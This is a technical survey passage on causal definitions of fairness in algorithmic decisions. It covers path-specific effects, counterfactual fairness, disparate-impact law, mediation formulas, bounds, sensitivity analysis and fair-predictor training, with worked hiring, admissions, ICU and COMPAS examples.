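| Definition | Sex → score | Sex → rugby → score | Sex → fitness → score | Sex → rugby → fitness → score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No unresolved discrimination, with fitness as resolving | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| No proxy discrimination, with rugby as the stand-in | Not covered | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
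| Counterfactual fairness | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Path-specific fairness, with the direct route and all rugby routes unfair | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Wu and colleagues' unified definition | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses | Analyst chooses |

Unresolved discrimination depends on whether each route exists. The other definitions that block several routes are satisfied if the routes' effects cancel out, as they did when the company subtracted points for rugby.

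### A judgement that data cannot make

Nabi and Shpitser point out that a physical fitness test may be appropriate for construction jobs but not for accounting. Suppose our company also hires accountants, using the same score and a similar pool of applicants. The graph, coefficients and data are the same for both jobs, and the pathway from sex through fitness gives a man 5 points in each. We may accept those points for construction because the work requires strength, but for accounting they are an arbitrary penalty on women. A larger sample or a better estimate would not reveal this difference, because it depends on what the job requires and on what we think an employer may reasonably ask.

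Researchers disagree in the same way about Berkeley admissions, though they can accept the same graph and numbers. Chiappa and Gillam write that the effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair, while Loftus and colleagues allow that it may be.

Calling a whole pathway fair or unfair can also be too crude. A construction company might require applicants to lift 50 kilograms when nothing on the site weighs more than 25. Strength would still be relevant to the work, but the extra 25 kilograms would exclude women for no job-related reason. The analyst has to judge whether the pass mark is justified as well as whether strength should affect hiring.

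An analyst who adopts counterfactual fairness must still make such judgements, even though it needs no list of unfair pathways. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, observe that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Someone must also decide which attributes to protect. Fawkes and colleagues took the original counterfactual fairness paper to require protecting any cause of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race. Silva replies that this was only a suggestion, and that the choice is a value judgement nobody should leave to an automated procedure.

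### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and business necessity

American employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

Disparate treatment corresponds most closely to the direct effect. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, cites the Bethlehem Steel ruling quoted earlier. In that 1996 ruling, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit said the "central question" in any employment-discrimination case is what would have happened if the person's race or sex had been different and everything else had been the same. Nabi and Shpitser translate this into the formula Y(1, M(0)), in which the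 decision-maker sees a man but the applicant's other characteristics are still those she has as a woman. Our applicant's score would then rise from 54 to 58.

The match is imperfect because disparate treatment also depends on the employer's reasons, which the graph does not represent. A company that favors rugby players in order to keep women out discriminates deliberately, even though the effect of sex on hiring runs through a mediator.

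Disparate impact corresponds to the indirect routes, and business necessity determines which of them the law excuses. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News, sets out the traditional steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
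3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

An employer who succeeds at the second step has in effect shown that the mediator is a resolving variable. The construction company could probably show this for its fitness test, although a plaintiff might reply that a test of the lifting done on site would exclude fewer women. The company would have little justification for requiring the fitness test of accountants.

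But the usual statistical evidence of disparate impact includes differences that the attribute did not cause. Under the federal 80% rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Women's admission rate across Berkeley's six departments was 68% of men's, which would have triggered the rule. A gap caused entirely by a confounder can trigger it too, whereas every definition in the table covers only effects of the attribute or of its stand-in.

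In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. A 2025 executive order had already led the department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to drop disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines.

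The opinion would also weaken the business-necessity test. According to Knappenberger, employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. In causal terms, almost any mediator an employer chose to use would then be a resolving variable.

### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Because counterfactual fairness blocks every pathway, it can look like a requirement for equal selection rates, or demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are essentially equivalent. Half of their argument, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, is sound in simple models. If the protected attribute is a root and independent of the background terms, those terms have the same distribution in every group, so a counterfactually fair prediction must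 as well.

Bhadane and colleagues prove the same result for Berkeley, assuming no hidden confounders. Since the university admitted men at a higher overall rate than women, its decisions would not have been counterfactually fair even if every department had ignored sex. Anyone who considers department choice a fair pathway should therefore use a path-specific definition of fairness.

Selection can make a counterfactually fair rating violate demographic parity. In the law-school example, a disability lowers test scores by 10 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply. Suppose the school rates applicants by averaging the scores they would have with and without the disability. This rating is counterfactually fair because switching the disability leaves both scores unchanged. Every disabled applicant gets 65, the average of 60 and 70. The other applicants get 55 or 65, for an average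 of 60. The group averages differ because the disabled applicants are, on average, more talented.

Silva uses a similar rating to answer Fawkes and colleagues' complaint that exceptional disabled candidates could be treated as average. He shows that if a disability never raises anyone's score, a disabled candidate will never be rated below another candidate with the same actual score. Both his result and the complaint are correct. The complaint was about a model that wrongly makes disability a root among applicants. Such a model estimates that the disabled applicants would have averaged 65 without the disability, and their rating falls to 62.5. That is still above the 60 the model gives to others who scored 60, but it equals the average for all the other applicants.

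In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and build a counterfactually fair one from it. They define each person's latent variable (an unobserved background characteristic) as the original predictor's output, and the new predictor returns this variable. Switching the attribute does not change the new predictor's output, because they define the latent variable as something the attribute does not affect.

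Silva objects that labelling a number a latent variable does not make it a cause, and gives a counterexample. In a numerical version of it, women average 60 on a test and men 70, both with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer rates people by how many standard deviations they score above the average for their sex. If the scores are normally distributed, the ratings have the same distribution for both sexes, so demographic parity holds.

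A woman who scored 80 has a rating of 2. Her rating as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that people would have as women and as men. If ρ = 1, she would have scored 90 and her rating would still be 2. If ρ = 0.5, she would have scored 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 80 on average, so her average rating would be 1 and the employer's rule would not be counterfactually fair. We cannot estimate ρ from data because nobody takes the test as both a woman and a man.

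Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result applies only when the modeller may choose the causal model, and that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness in a model fixed in advance. Their construction does give a reason to distrust certificates of fairness, because a company could choose a model under which its predictor passes, and a critic could choose another that fits the same data but under which the predictor fails.

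Demographic parity is even less informative when the attribute itself has causes. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an employer in a state that prohibits discrimination based on past convictions. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. In this extreme example, 99% of the men and 1% of the women have convictions. The overall hiring rates are 5.95% for people with convictions and 5.15% for people without, which looks like near equality. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%.

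### When a group criterion can serve as a test

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask when an observable criterion can take the place of the counterfactual one. They prove that the answer depends on how the data became biased:

- **Measurement error:** if race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
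- **Selection on the outcome:** if both illness and social class affect who gets a laboratory test, and the dataset contains only people who were tested, it is equivalent to equalised odds.
- **Selection on the predictors:** if a bank has data only on its own customers, and both their financial records and their protected attribute affected whether they joined, it is equivalent to calibration.

They checked this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute, adding each bias in turn and training a counterfactually fair predictor. The differences between groups were close to zero only for the criterion that the theorem names:

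| Bias added | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equalised odds | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The equivalence requires three further conditions. The protected attribute must share no causes with the features or the outcome. Its association with the outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know the attribute, only the features it does not affect give more information about the outcome. And the graph must be faithful, so that no effects happen to cancel.

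Our construction company fails the second condition if fitness affects how well people do the job, because sex affects fitness. The third condition is doubtful whenever a predictor was designed to meet a group criterion. The employer in Silva's counterexample achieved demographic parity by cancelling the effect of sex on the distribution of ratings. Anthis and Veitch propose using existing tools for group criteria to enforce counterfactual fairness, but those tools can produce the same kind of cancellation. The experiment does not address this problem, because it measured the group criteria on a predictor that was already counterfactually fair. It is safer to use the theorem only to find violations. Where demographic parity is the matching criterion, unequal selection rates show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, but equal rates do not show that it is.

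## Measuring how much of a disparity runs along each pathway

After choosing the unfair pathways, an analyst has to measure how much of the gap between two groups each one produces. In the construction company's linear model, multiplying the coefficients along each pathway was enough. This generally fails for yes-or-no decisions such as admission or parole, so researchers use definitions of a pathway's effect that work for equations of any form.

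### Natural direct and indirect effects

A hypothetical university has an easier department and a competitive one. Of the applicants, 30% of the men and 70% of the women apply to the competitive department, and the rest apply to the easier one. The competitive department admits 30% of its male applicants and 25% of its female applicants, while the easier department admits 60% of men and 55% of women. Overall, the university admits 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 51% of men and 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 34% of women, a gap of −17 percentage points (women's rate minus men's).

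To divide this gap, we again use Y(a, M(a′)), which researchers call a nested counterfactual. Here a is the sex the university responds to, and a′ is the sex that determines the choice of department. There are four combinations:

| | Departments as men choose them | Departments as women choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 51% | 39% |
| Women's admission rates | 46% | 34% |

Let a′ be the baseline (here, man) and a the value we switch to (woman). Nabi and Shpitser define the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) as

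NDE = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

NIE = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

where E is the population average. The direct effect is 46 − 51 = −5 points, and the indirect effect through department is 34 − 46 = −12 points. They add up to the total effect because the middle term cancels. The effects are "natural" in that people keep the department they would have chosen anyway, instead of all going to one that the analyst picks.

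Nobody chooses a department as a man and then faces the committee as a woman, so we never observe the 46% directly. The mediation formula computes the direct effect from ordinary data:

NDE = Σ (E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a′, m, c]) p(m | a′, c) p(c)

The sum runs over the values m of the mediator and c of any measured confounders C. Our university has no confounders, so the formula weights the difference between women's and men's admission rates in each department by the share of men who apply there: 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × (−0.05) = −0.05.

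The formula requires three kinds of independence among people with the same value of C:

- **Attribute and mediator:** M(a′) is independent of A. Nothing unmeasured affects both sex and choice of department.
- **Attribute, mediator and outcome:** Y(a, m) is independent of A and M together. Hidden technical preparation that affected both department and admission would violate this.
- **Sequential ignorability:** Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), even when a and a′ differ.

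Sequential ignorability is the strangest of these assumptions because it relates the department someone would choose as a man to the decision they would receive as a woman. No experiment can observe both for the same person. The assumption follows from the graph if the background terms are independent and the attribute doesn't affect any other variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

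Some statisticians prefer to avoid such combinations by splitting the treatment into parts. Nabi and Shpitser use the example of smoking, which consists of nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch delivers the nicotine without the smoke. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a theory whose claims future randomised trials could test. For admissions, such a trial would change the sex stated on the forms after applicants had chosen their departments.

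### Why the order of the switches matters

In the invented university, women are 5 points behind in both departments, so it makes no difference whose choice of department we hold fixed, but at Berkeley it makes a large difference. If we assume there are no hidden confounders, we can apply the mediation formula to the six-department data. If women had chosen departments as men did, 51.6% of them would have been admitted, compared with 44.5% of men, a direct advantage of 7.1 points for women. If men had chosen departments as women did, 30.2% of them would have been admitted, compared with 30.4% of women, an advantage of only 0.2 points for women.

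The reason is department A, the only one where women did much better than men. It attracted 31% of the male applicants but only 6% of the female ones, so it gets much more weight in the first calculation. The second calculation is the right one for judging whether the committees harmed the women who actually applied, because it weights each department by the share of those women who applied there.

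The indirect effect changes too, from −21.3 points with women's admission rates to −14.3 with men's. Some papers measure both effects from the same baseline. With men as the baseline at Berkeley, the effects are +7.1 and −14.3, which add up to −7.2, although the gap is −14.2. Readers comparing published decompositions therefore need to check which combination each one uses.

### Effects along one pathway among several

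With two mediators, an analyst may want the effect along a single chain of arrows. In a yes-or-no version of the construction company's problem, with the same arrows as before, people either play rugby or not (R), pass the fitness test or not (F), and get the job or not (Y). To isolate the effect of being a man (1) instead of a woman (0) along sex → fitness → hiring, we use the nested counterfactual Y(0, R(0), F(1, R(0))). Here the recruiters see a woman with a woman's rugby history, but her fitness responds to sex as a man's would.

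We can compute its average with the edge g-formula:

Σ E[Y | A = 0, r, f] p(f | A = 1, r) p(r | A = 0)

Each factor is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. The factor contains the new value of A if the arrow from A to that variable is on the chosen pathway, and the baseline value otherwise. If there are confounders C, we calculate this sum for each value of C and average the results.

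Suppose 20% of women play rugby. Women who play pass the test 50% of the time, and women who don't pass 30% of the time. For men, the rates are 80% and 60%. Women's overall pass rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34%. If women kept their rugby histories but had men's pass rates, it would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 64%, which is 30 points higher. If passing raises a woman's chance of being hired by 40 points whether or not she plays, the effect along the pathway from sex through the test to hiring is 0.30 × 40 = 12 points.

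An average over all applicants may be easier to obtain than an average for a subgroup. In *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) give a graph with hidden variables in which the data determine the distribution of Y(a, M(a′)) for the whole population but not for people with a given value of C. Their algorithm finds a formula for such a subgroup effect whenever one exists.

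### What even a randomised experiment cannot reveal

Let U be a fair coin and compare two models:

Model 1: Y = U

Model 2: Y = A xor U

The operation xor gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with Y = 1 among people observed to have A = 0 or A = 1 | 50% in each group | 50% in each group |
| Share with Y = 1 if an experimenter sets A to 0 | 50% | 50% |
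| Share with Y = 1 if an experimenter sets A to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| People whose outcome changes when A changes | None | Everyone |

The imaginary department, whose two readers each admitted only one sex, followed model 2. Setting Y itself would not help, since A doesn't depend on it. A trial assigns each person one value of A, so researchers can learn the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1) from it, but not their joint distribution. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using a background term that has three values. Switching the attribute changes everyone's outcome in one of their models and a third of people's outcomes in the other, yet every possible experiment gives the same results in both.

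An auditor can do better if the decision-maker is a computer program, by running it twice on the same file with the same random numbers, once with each value of the attribute. This shows both decisions, but only for the direct effect. What the applicant's other features would have been still depends on the causal model.

### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects depend on the information that the coin example shows is missing. Suppose the construction company treats fitness as a resolving variable, and so accepts every route through it, but considers the recruiters' preference for rugby players unfair. To measure the effect of sex along sex → rugby → hiring alone, we need Y(0, R(1), F(0, R(0))). Here the recruiters respond to the rugby history a female applicant would have had as a man, while her fitness reflects the history she has as a woman.

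Avin and colleagues call rugby a recanting witness here, because it has to respond to one value of the attribute along one route and to a different value along the other. In general, a recanting witness is a mediator that the attribute reaches along a chosen pathway and that has both a chosen and an unchosen route to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that in a graph with no hidden confounders, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

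This example shows how much can remain unknown. Half of the women and half of the men play rugby. Of those who play, 80% pass the fitness test, compared with 30% of those who don't, and the company hires everyone who plays and passes. Sex affects only who plays. The hiring rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for both sexes.

- If R = U, the same people would play whatever their sex. Switching sex along sex → rugby → hiring changes nothing, so the effect is 0.
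- If R = A xor U, the people who would play as men are those who do not play as women. Only 30% of them would pass the test, so the hiring rate becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% and the effect is −25 points.

Both cases agree with all the data and with any experiment on sex, rugby or fitness.

In an example from Avin and colleagues, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that doctors prescribe for it. A researcher cannot isolate the part of AZT's effect that runs through antibiotics, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. AZT also causes headaches, which are treated with painkillers. In their graph, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so a researcher can isolate the effect along that pathway.

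Linear models are an exception. If hiring scores add points for rugby and fitness, the average score depends only on the average of each, and it doesn't matter which fitness results go with which rugby histories. This is why we could calculate an unfair effect of 10 points earlier for the company with fitness as a resolving variable. If the company's real rule were not linear, no amount of data would justify that figure. An analyst can avoid the problem by making a single judgement about all the routes that start with the same arrow from the attribute, such as treating every effect of the difference in rugby experience as unfair.

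### Gaps that the attribute did not cause

So far, the protected attribute has not shared a cause with any other variable. When it does, part of the gap is a spurious effect, which arises because the groups differ in their confounders. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) illustrates this with a lawsuit over religious discrimination in an imaginary society. Education makes people there less religious, and a company hires only the highly educated. Believers also tend to live near religious institutions, but the company ignores both belief and address.

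Suppose 80% of non-believers and 30% of believers are highly educated. Believers are then 50 points less likely to be hired. The direct, indirect and total effects of belief are all zero, because changing an applicant's belief would change neither their education nor the decision. (In the paper's own version, the company hires every non-believer and no believer. That would make belief and education impossible to tell apart in the data, so milder figures are better for the purpose.)

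Zhang and Bareinboim's causal explanation formula divides any such gap into three parts. In this report's notation, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] is the sum of

- the spurious effect, E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0];
- the indirect effect, E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1];
- the direct effect, E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1].

The spurious effect compares two different groups of people under the same value of the attribute. The other two follow the group with A = 1 as we switch the attribute first for the mediators and then for the decision. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, all three are identifiable. The spurious effect, for example, is

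The part of the disparity that runs through the confounders is Σ E[Y | A = 0, m, c] p(m | A = 0, c) (p(c | A = 1) − p(c | A = 0)), where the sum is over the values m of the mediators and c of the confounders. This is the change in the average outcome Y when the distribution of the confounders shifts from that of group A = 0 to that of group A = 1, while the mediators and the outcome keep their conditional distributions from group A = 0.

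The gap between two groups can be small even when the effects along individual routes are large. In one simulation, the groups' outcome rates differed by less than one point, yet switching the attribute on the direct route alone lowered the rate by 81 points, and switching it on the indirect route alone lowered it by 80. The two routes interacted much as A and U do in the xor model, so the second switch undid the effect of the first.

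The researchers also use the decomposition to interpret the American legal requirement that affirmative action be "narrowly tailored". At our invented university, the choice of department leaves women 12 points behind. By the researchers' definition, a direct advantage for women of up to 12 points would be narrowly tailored, while a larger one would put men behind. This definition is a proposal by computer scientists. They count the whole 12-point gap as something to correct, which a university that considers department choice fair would dispute.

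### Race and survival in intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied this decomposition to hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients from 181 hospitals, 3.7% of them Indigenous. The US data covered 38,844 black and white patients at one Boston hospital, 11.9% of them black. The confounders were age, sex and, in the Australian data only, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic health, reason for admission and severity of illness.

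The table gives the death rate of the majority group minus that of the minority group, in percentage points:

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The observed gaps in Australia and Boston have opposite signs, but each component has the same sign in both places. The spurious effect favours minority patients, mainly because they were on average 13.6 years younger in Australia and 6.3 years younger in Boston. The indirect effect harms them because they arrived in worse chronic health and more often as emergencies.

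The direct effect also favours minority patients, who were more likely to survive than other patients with the same measured characteristics. The researchers suspect that this reflects selection into intensive care rather than better treatment in hospital. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter after elective surgery. If poor access to primary care leads people to enter intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier, these patients may be less ill than their records suggest. The survival advantage appeared for medical admissions but not for surgical ones, which fits this explanation.

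The researchers divided the Australian patients into twelve combinations of age and type of admission. The survival advantage tended to be greater where the excess in admissions was greater, but the correlation of 0.45 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.68) is only moderate support. The case still illustrates the risk of equating the direct effect with discrimination, since an estimated direct effect includes every difference that the measured variables do not capture.

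The spurious effect has a similar weakness. Plečko and colleagues think that minority patients arrive younger mostly because of chronic illness or poor access to care. If race affects access to care, then race causes part of the age difference, but the model treats that part as confounding.

### Bounds for effects that the data do not determine

When an unfair effect is not identifiable, Nabi and Shpitser reject improvised corrections. They would rather have a method fail than use it to approve a practice that still discriminates. An analyst can instead add assumptions or report every value of the effect that is compatible with the data.

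We can do the latter by hand for the rugby example. Let q be the share of people who would play as men but not as women. The hiring rate after the switch is 0.8(0.5 − q) + 0.3q = 0.4 − 0.5q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the effect lies between −25 and 0 percentage points.

Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed bounds for counterfactual fairness in 2019. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a method for any counterfactual measure, as long as the observed variables have a limited number of values. It uses a discovery algorithm and background knowledge to draw a graph that may include hidden confounders, then samples thousands of causal models that fit the graph and the data. The search does not have to cover every conceivable confounder, because hidden variables also need only a limited number of values. For four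 yes-or-no variables with hidden links among all of them, 17 values are enough to reproduce both the data and the effect.

They tested the method on COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high risk. The table shows how much each component contributes to the gap, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants against all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
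| Over 30 against under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men against women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The researchers report a spurious effect of 25.5 ± 2% for race. Their graph has no causal route from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction and the spurious effect equals the whole observed gap. The narrow interval therefore gives little information about hidden confounding. If the criminal record were treated as a mediator, as in Plečko and Bareinboim's template, some of the gap could be an indirect effect.

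Rho and colleagues also describe the result, incorrectly, as how much risk scores would rise if people of other races had been black. In their graph, changing a person's race would not change the score. They argue more convincingly that the effect is still unfair, because a scoring program could infer something like a postcode from its inputs and use it against black defendants. The results for age and sex are more typical of what bounds can achieve. The spurious effect of age could be large in either direction, which would not help a court much.

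### Sensitivity to unmeasured confounding

Bounds that allow for any hidden confounder are often too wide to be useful. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong the confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose that belonging to a disadvantaged group lowers a person's grades by 8 points, and that grades affect a job rating. A regression of the rating on group and grades gives a direct effect of −6 points. A hidden common cause of grades and rating would make their background terms correlated, with some correlation p. If the model is linear and the unexplained variation in grades and in the rating has the same standard deviation, the true direct effect is

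−6 − 8p/√(1 − p²).

| Correlation p | True direct effect |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −3.5 |
| 0 | −6 |
| 0.3 | −8.5 |
| 0.6 | −12 |

Every row fits the data equally well, so someone who knows the job has to judge which correlations are plausible. A hidden talent that improves both grades and ratings would make p positive, and the regression would then understate the discrimination. The direct effect would be zero only if a hidden factor raised grades and lowered ratings strongly enough to produce a correlation of −0.6.

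Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply the same idea to predictors:

1. Fit a causal model without hidden confounding, infer each person's background terms and train a predictor that uses only those terms.
2. Fit a second model in which the background terms may be correlated, up to a chosen limit.
3. Use the second model to work out each person's features with the protected attribute switched.
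4. Infer background terms from these features with the first model, and measure how far the prediction moves.

They measure unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction, which would be zero if the first model were correct. With two features, they calculate it for each correlation in turn. With more than two, they use an optimisation algorithm to search for the combination of correlations within the limit that produces the most unfairness.

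The researchers tried this on two datasets, with race as the protected attribute in both. They predicted American law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and admission-test scores, and British health service staff's health from three measures of job satisfaction in a 2014 survey. The unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, levelled off, and rose again near the upper end. The researchers suspect that, for the law students, a slight error in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last, so the shape of the curve may reveal little about confounding.

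They also report that the predictor remained fairer at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the predictions differed from those of the supposedly fair predictor, not how much the predictions would change if race changed.

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that lenders publish such a range as part of an audit. Their measure is the share of people whose decision changes when the attribute is switched along the prohibited pathways. In a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the measure was 20.4% for the direct effect of sex, and the lower end of its interval stayed at or above 17.2% for every strength of hidden confounder they tried. On simulated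 loan applications with direct discrimination built in, the measure was 43.0% with the correct graph but 1.2% when they left out the arrow from sex to the decision. Varying the strength of a hidden confounder would not correct for that omission.

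## Training a predictor that ignores the unfair pathways

An analyst who finds an unfair effect in past decisions usually wants a predictor that will not repeat it. Researchers have proposed three main ways to train one, which we can compare on an invented example. An employer predicts job ratings Y from a test mark M. Members of a disadvantaged group (A = 1) get lower marks on average, and lower ratings for the same mark:

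M = 60 − 8A + e

Y = 10 + 0.5M − 3A

Half of the applicants belong to the group, and e, the background term of the mark, has mean 0 and variance 44. The direct effect of A on the rating is −3 points, and the effect through the mark is 0.5 × (−8) = −4 points. An applicant with A = 1 and a mark of 58 has e = 6 and a predicted rating of 36. With A = 0 and the same e, her mark would have been 66 and her rating 43.

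Deleting A from the data reduces the gap only from 7 points to 4.8. A regression of the rating on the mark alone gives 2.9 + 0.6M, so her rating would be 37.7, against 42.5 had she not belonged to the group. The weight on the mark rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because a low mark is partly a sign of A = 1, so the weight now includes some of the direct penalty.

### Using only what the attribute does not affect

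To make a predictor counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues train it on variables that the attribute does not affect, including inferred background terms:

1. Draw many samples of each person's background terms, given their features and their protected attribute.
2. Put all the samples into an enlarged training set, each paired with the person's actual outcome.
3. Fit a predictor that uses only the sampled terms and any observed variables that the attribute does not affect.
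4. For a new person, infer the background terms in the same way and average the predictions.

In our example we can calculate e exactly, and the best predictor of this kind is 36.5 + 0.5e. It predicts 39.5 for the applicant and for everyone else with e = 6.

The amount of causal knowledge the method needs depends on the inputs the analyst chooses for the predictor. At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed variables that the attribute does not affect, so the analyst needs to know little more than which variables those are. At Level 2, the analyst assumes a latent variable that influences the observed ones with some randomness. At Level 3, the analyst assumes full equations, typically with an additive error term for each variable, and uses these terms as inputs.

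Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the admission test (LSAT). They believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and test scores, which left nothing to use at Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's "knowledge", independent of race and sex, affects earlier grades, LSAT and first-year grades. For Level 3, they regressed earlier grades and LSAT on race and sex and kept the residuals, the parts that race and sex did not predict. These were the errors on the fifth of the data they had held back:

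| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. The paper does not give the error from predicting the average grade for everyone, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the full model's predictive power the fair predictors kept.

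To check the two ordinary predictors for unfairness, the researchers simulated students from the Level 2 model with their original and switched attributes. The full model's predictions shifted when the researchers switched race but hardly at all when they switched sex, which had little effect on grades or scores in the fitted model. The unaware model's predictions shifted less. This check is valid only if the Level 2 model is correct. But everyone in the survey had already entered law school, so knowledge and race may well be correlated among them, the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues raised about such data.

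*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the Level 2 model again, but only for black and white students. The knowledge-based predictor has an error of 1.086. The paper's method adjusts an ordinary predictor so that the two races' predictions match within each interval of inferred ability. Its error is 1.054, and its measure of remaining unfairness is 0.009, compared with 0.088 for a competing method of about the same accuracy. The fairness guarantee still fails if inferred ability depends on race.

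### Fitting the model under a constraint

Kusner and colleagues' procedure removes every effect of the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove only the effect along the unfair pathways, and their solution is to limit that effect while fitting the model:

maximise L(D; α) over α, subject to ε₁ ≤ g(D) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood, the probability of the data D under a model with parameters α. g is an estimate of the unfair path-specific effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits of the effect the analyst will tolerate. The solution approximates a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the observed one among those that keep the unfair effect within these limits.

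New applicants, however, come from the actual world. If both pathways in our example are unfair, the applicant's mark of 58 includes the loss of 8 points, and the employer can't treat it as a mark from the fair world. There is no unique way to work out her mark in that world, so Nabi and Shpitser average over all possible marks. Their predictor uses only variables whose distribution is the same in both worlds.

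Which variables those are depends on how the analyst estimates the effect. An estimate based on the mediation formula constrains the models of both the mediator and the outcome, so only the attribute and the confounders C remain available:

prediction = Σ E*[Y | A, m, C] p*(m | A, C)

The sum runs over the values m of the mediator, and the asterisks mark the fair world. Our example has no confounders, so everyone would get the same rating of 36.5 and the test would be useless to the employer.

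On the COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser treated the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They constrained this odds ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy was 67.8% without the constraint, 66.4% with it, and 64.0% when they dropped race instead. A constrained model can be more accurate than one without race because it may still use race in ways that cancel out on average.

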